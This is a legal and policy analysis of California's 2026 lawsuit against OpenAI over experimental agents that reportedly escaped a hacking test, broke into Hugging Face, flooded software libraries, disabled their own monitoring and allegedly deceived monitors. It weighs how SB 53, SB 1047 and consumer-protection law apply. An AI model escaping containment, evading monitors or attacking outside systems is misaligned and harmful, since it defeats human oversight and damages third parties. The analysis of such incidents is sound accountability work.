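The state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), probably because nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the damage was far too small for the attack to count as a catastrophe.

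The only other category that might fit is a model's deception of its developer. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, so the exclusion probably would not apply. Whether they deceived OpenAI or just went unnoticed is a question of fact. In November Bonta alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He was describing the company's models in general, but if he can prove that the July agents did this, the state may have been wrong about the threshold.

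State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said the governor made a mistake by vetoing the first bill and signing a narrower one. He has a good argument on reporting. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. This definition fits the July agents well, although OpenAI could have disputed that they increased the risk.

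Along with the veto, late amendments to SB 53 helped create the gap by adding the injury requirement. So the legislature could close much of the gap by removing a few words, without bringing back the rest of SB 1047.

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that the models could not get around internal controls. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, and was the first major AI company to ask for changes to it.

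The proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents flooded a public software library with unwanted packages and made thousands of edits to a public wiki, but these acts might not qualify because neither necessarily involved confidential information. An attack on OpenAI's own systems would not qualify, because the definition covers only attacks on other organisations. SB 1047's wording would be a better model for an amendment.

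No such amendment was known to have become law by early December. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's two-year session ended, which left little time to pass one. A new session opens on 7 December.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

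The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state is not seeking SB 53's penalties. It could still argue that a violation of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but reports on the suit by Xinhua, EconoTimes and other news outlets mention no such claim.

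Bonta may have had several reasons for leaving SB 53 aside. The state had already said that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. SB 53 has no injunction clause for the attorney general and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Bonta could still have argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework, but the framework's wording makes that difficult. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The security section is more promising for the state, because OpenAI promises there that "environments are continuously monitored".

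The claim under the Unfair Competition Law is largely about deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left safeguards off experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. As attorney general, he has to prove only that these assurances were likely to mislead the public, not that anyone relied on them or lost money. The state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). This is close to a claim under SB 53, but OpenAI no longer treats the Preparedness Framework as its SB 53 framework.

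A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a town's air. Abatement means ending the nuisance, either by stopping the activity or by paying to clean up after it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

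Public nuisance is a flexible claim with an uneven record in California. In 2000 local governments began a nuisance case against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. A court ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove the paint, an appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a similar claim against four makers of opioid painkillers, because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing, rather than proper medical use, had caused the harm.

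OpenAI's position is worse than the drug makers' in one respect, because it ran the agents itself, whereas doctors and patients came between the drug companies and the harm. But the attack on Hugging Face is over, while the lead paint was still on the walls of people's homes, so OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the problem and that nothing remains to abate. The state says the danger continues. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in the autumn that agents working inside the company had disabled their monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

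The strength of the evidence varies a lot from one allegation to the next.

| Point | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | Both companies acknowledge it |
| The attackers took about 17,600 actions | From Hugging Face's logs; the state repeats the figure |
| About 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them attacked | The state's allegation |
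| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but disclosed only 27 cases | The state's account of what OpenAI told investigators |
| OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public | The state's allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state's allegation; OpenAI says it has cooperated |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Doing the same thing as competitors is no defence to a nuisance claim, but industry practice could still matter as evidence of which precautions were feasible and whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable.

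The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants civil penalties, the return of money or property OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. The profits would be hard to calculate, since the agents were experimental and had no customers.

By early December, no court ruling or formal OpenAI response had been reported. That is not surprising, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. In his latest public comment, a newsletter of 22 November, Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

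### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, and the state is seeking the maximum from each of the two defendants. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how many violations a judge counts. In *People v. Hyundai*, an unrelated case, the California Attorney General asks for mandatory penalties "for each act of unfair competition", but the facts of the OpenAI case could support several definitions of an act.

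| One violation is | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action by the attackers | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A user in California whom OpenAI misled | 1 million (illustrative) | $5 billion |

The state would have to prove every violation against both defendants to reach these totals. If the nonprofit had no part in the testing, the amounts in the first three rows fall by half.

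The most natural way to count the safety failures is by losses of control, but that produces a trivial penalty. Counting all 17,600 actions seems artificial, because they all resulted from OpenAI's single decision to run the test without enough protection. Even the resulting $88 million would be only about 0.012% of the $730 billion at which Gallagher reports investors valued the company.

The deception claim could be worth far more. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about encyclopaedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court applied a similar penalty clause in the state's false advertising law. It counted violations by the number of people who heard the false statements, not by the number of false statements. By that count, OpenAI's assurances about testing could have been one violation for each Californian who received them. The state would need a sensible way to estimate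 that number, since few people read a company's safety documents.

A judge could impose less than the maximum for each violation. Courts must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's wealth, and the constitutional limit on excessive fines would rule out the most extreme totals. Still, the range from $400,000 to $5 billion is so wide that neither side can know what a trial would cost OpenAI, which gives both a reason to settle.

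### The same facts under other laws

What follows is inference, because SB 1047 never took effect and the New York and Illinois laws do not start until January 2027.

SB 1047 would have helped the state most by giving it information. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it. It might also have had to report some of the earlier incidents. EconoTimes describes allegations that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a software library, in May and June, and that the library suspended new registrations for several days in May. A report on those events could have led the state to ask questions before July. But OpenAI would have had to notice them first, and the company says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it.

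SB 1047's main penalty depended on harm, but the required harm was small. Access to the five datasets might have counted as misappropriation of property, and the cost of repairs at Hugging Face as harm to it. The state would also have had to identify a duty that OpenAI broke. The bill's ban on using dangerous models exempted testing and evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The state would therefore have needed to show that the company had an inadequate safety protocol or had not followed it, and that this caused the break-in. If it succeeded, and the models had cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, close to the table's total for counting every action. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction under the bill itself.

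The RAISE Act and SB 315 would have left most of SB 53's gap open, since their definitions of a critical safety incident are much the same. New York's new office could try to close it with extra reporting duties. In Illinois, the independent auditor might not have looked closely at the test environment, since OpenAI promises little about unreleased models in its framework. In both states, the attorney general could have pursued misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

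| Law | Report of the July break-in | Main basis for a penalty | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not required, according to the state | Broken framework or misleading statement | Through other laws |
| SB 1047 | Probably required | Breach of a safety duty that caused harm | Under the bill itself |
| RAISE Act | Probably not required | Broken framework or misleading statement | Through other laws |
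| SB 315 | Probably not required | Broken framework or misleading statement | Through other laws |

### Other states and private groups

California Attorney General Rob Bonta was not the first to demand documents from OpenAI about hacking risks, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. But by early December, California's was the only known state lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

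Other attorneys general have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued in June, and its claims include public nuisance. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state named Altman personally as a defendant and wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. Eight more states sued on 14 October. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in their complaints. In a frontier safety case, states with small legal departments could share lawyers and technical experts in the same way.

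Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits filed their own case under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The complaint cites incidents involving several companies' agents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and an intrusion into an Australian government health database.

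Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law, and since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sue if it diverted its own resources to respond to a harmful practice. If they succeed, private groups will be able to seek court orders that SB 53 does not provide.

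### Expertise, information and speed

The California case gives some support to the view that an attorney general can manage without a specialised regulator. Eight lawyers from Bonta's office signed a detailed complaint about a technically complex attack. The American Bazaar had reported in March that the office was expanding its work on artificial intelligence.

But Hugging Face and OpenAI had done much of the technical work. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from its logs, and OpenAI had published its own account. Few victims of a cyberattack employ as many AI engineers as Hugging Face does, and when a developer skips a test, there is no victim to investigate. The state also has yet to face the hardest technical questions. At a trial, it would have to show what adequate isolation and monitoring look like, and OpenAI's experts would know far more about the company's systems than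 the state's experts would.

Lack of information has been a bigger problem than lack of expertise. The investigation did produce the most striking number in the case, the 80 losses of control. But California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative, and no judge has ruled on this. Bonta lacks the European Commission's power to fine a company for withholding information. Now that he has sued, he can use the ordinary rules for exchanging evidence, and a judge can settle disputes. This process is slow, and a better reporting law would have given him a list of incidents without it.

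Bonta moved quickly once the break-in was public, suing 17 weeks after OpenAI announced it. But nearly ten months after the Midas Project's first complaint, the state had announced nothing about it. The office may be investigating in private, and a few cases prove little. Still, the difference fits the prediction that attorneys general will pursue dramatic incidents sooner than broken written promises.

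The lawsuit has not stopped anything yet. A court order before trial would require a separate request, and none had been reported by early December. The only pause so far was OpenAI's own. According to Headwaters Wire, the state's complaint records that the company announced a halt to training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, more than six weeks before Bonta sued.

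Neither of the laws Bonta is using contains rules for testing AI models safely. If he wins, a judge in San Francisco will have to write those rules, and they will bind only OpenAI. A settlement could be more detailed, because OpenAI could agree to outside monitoring or to report every future loss of control. Other developers could still ignore it unless the nonprofits' case or a new law imposed similar duties on them.
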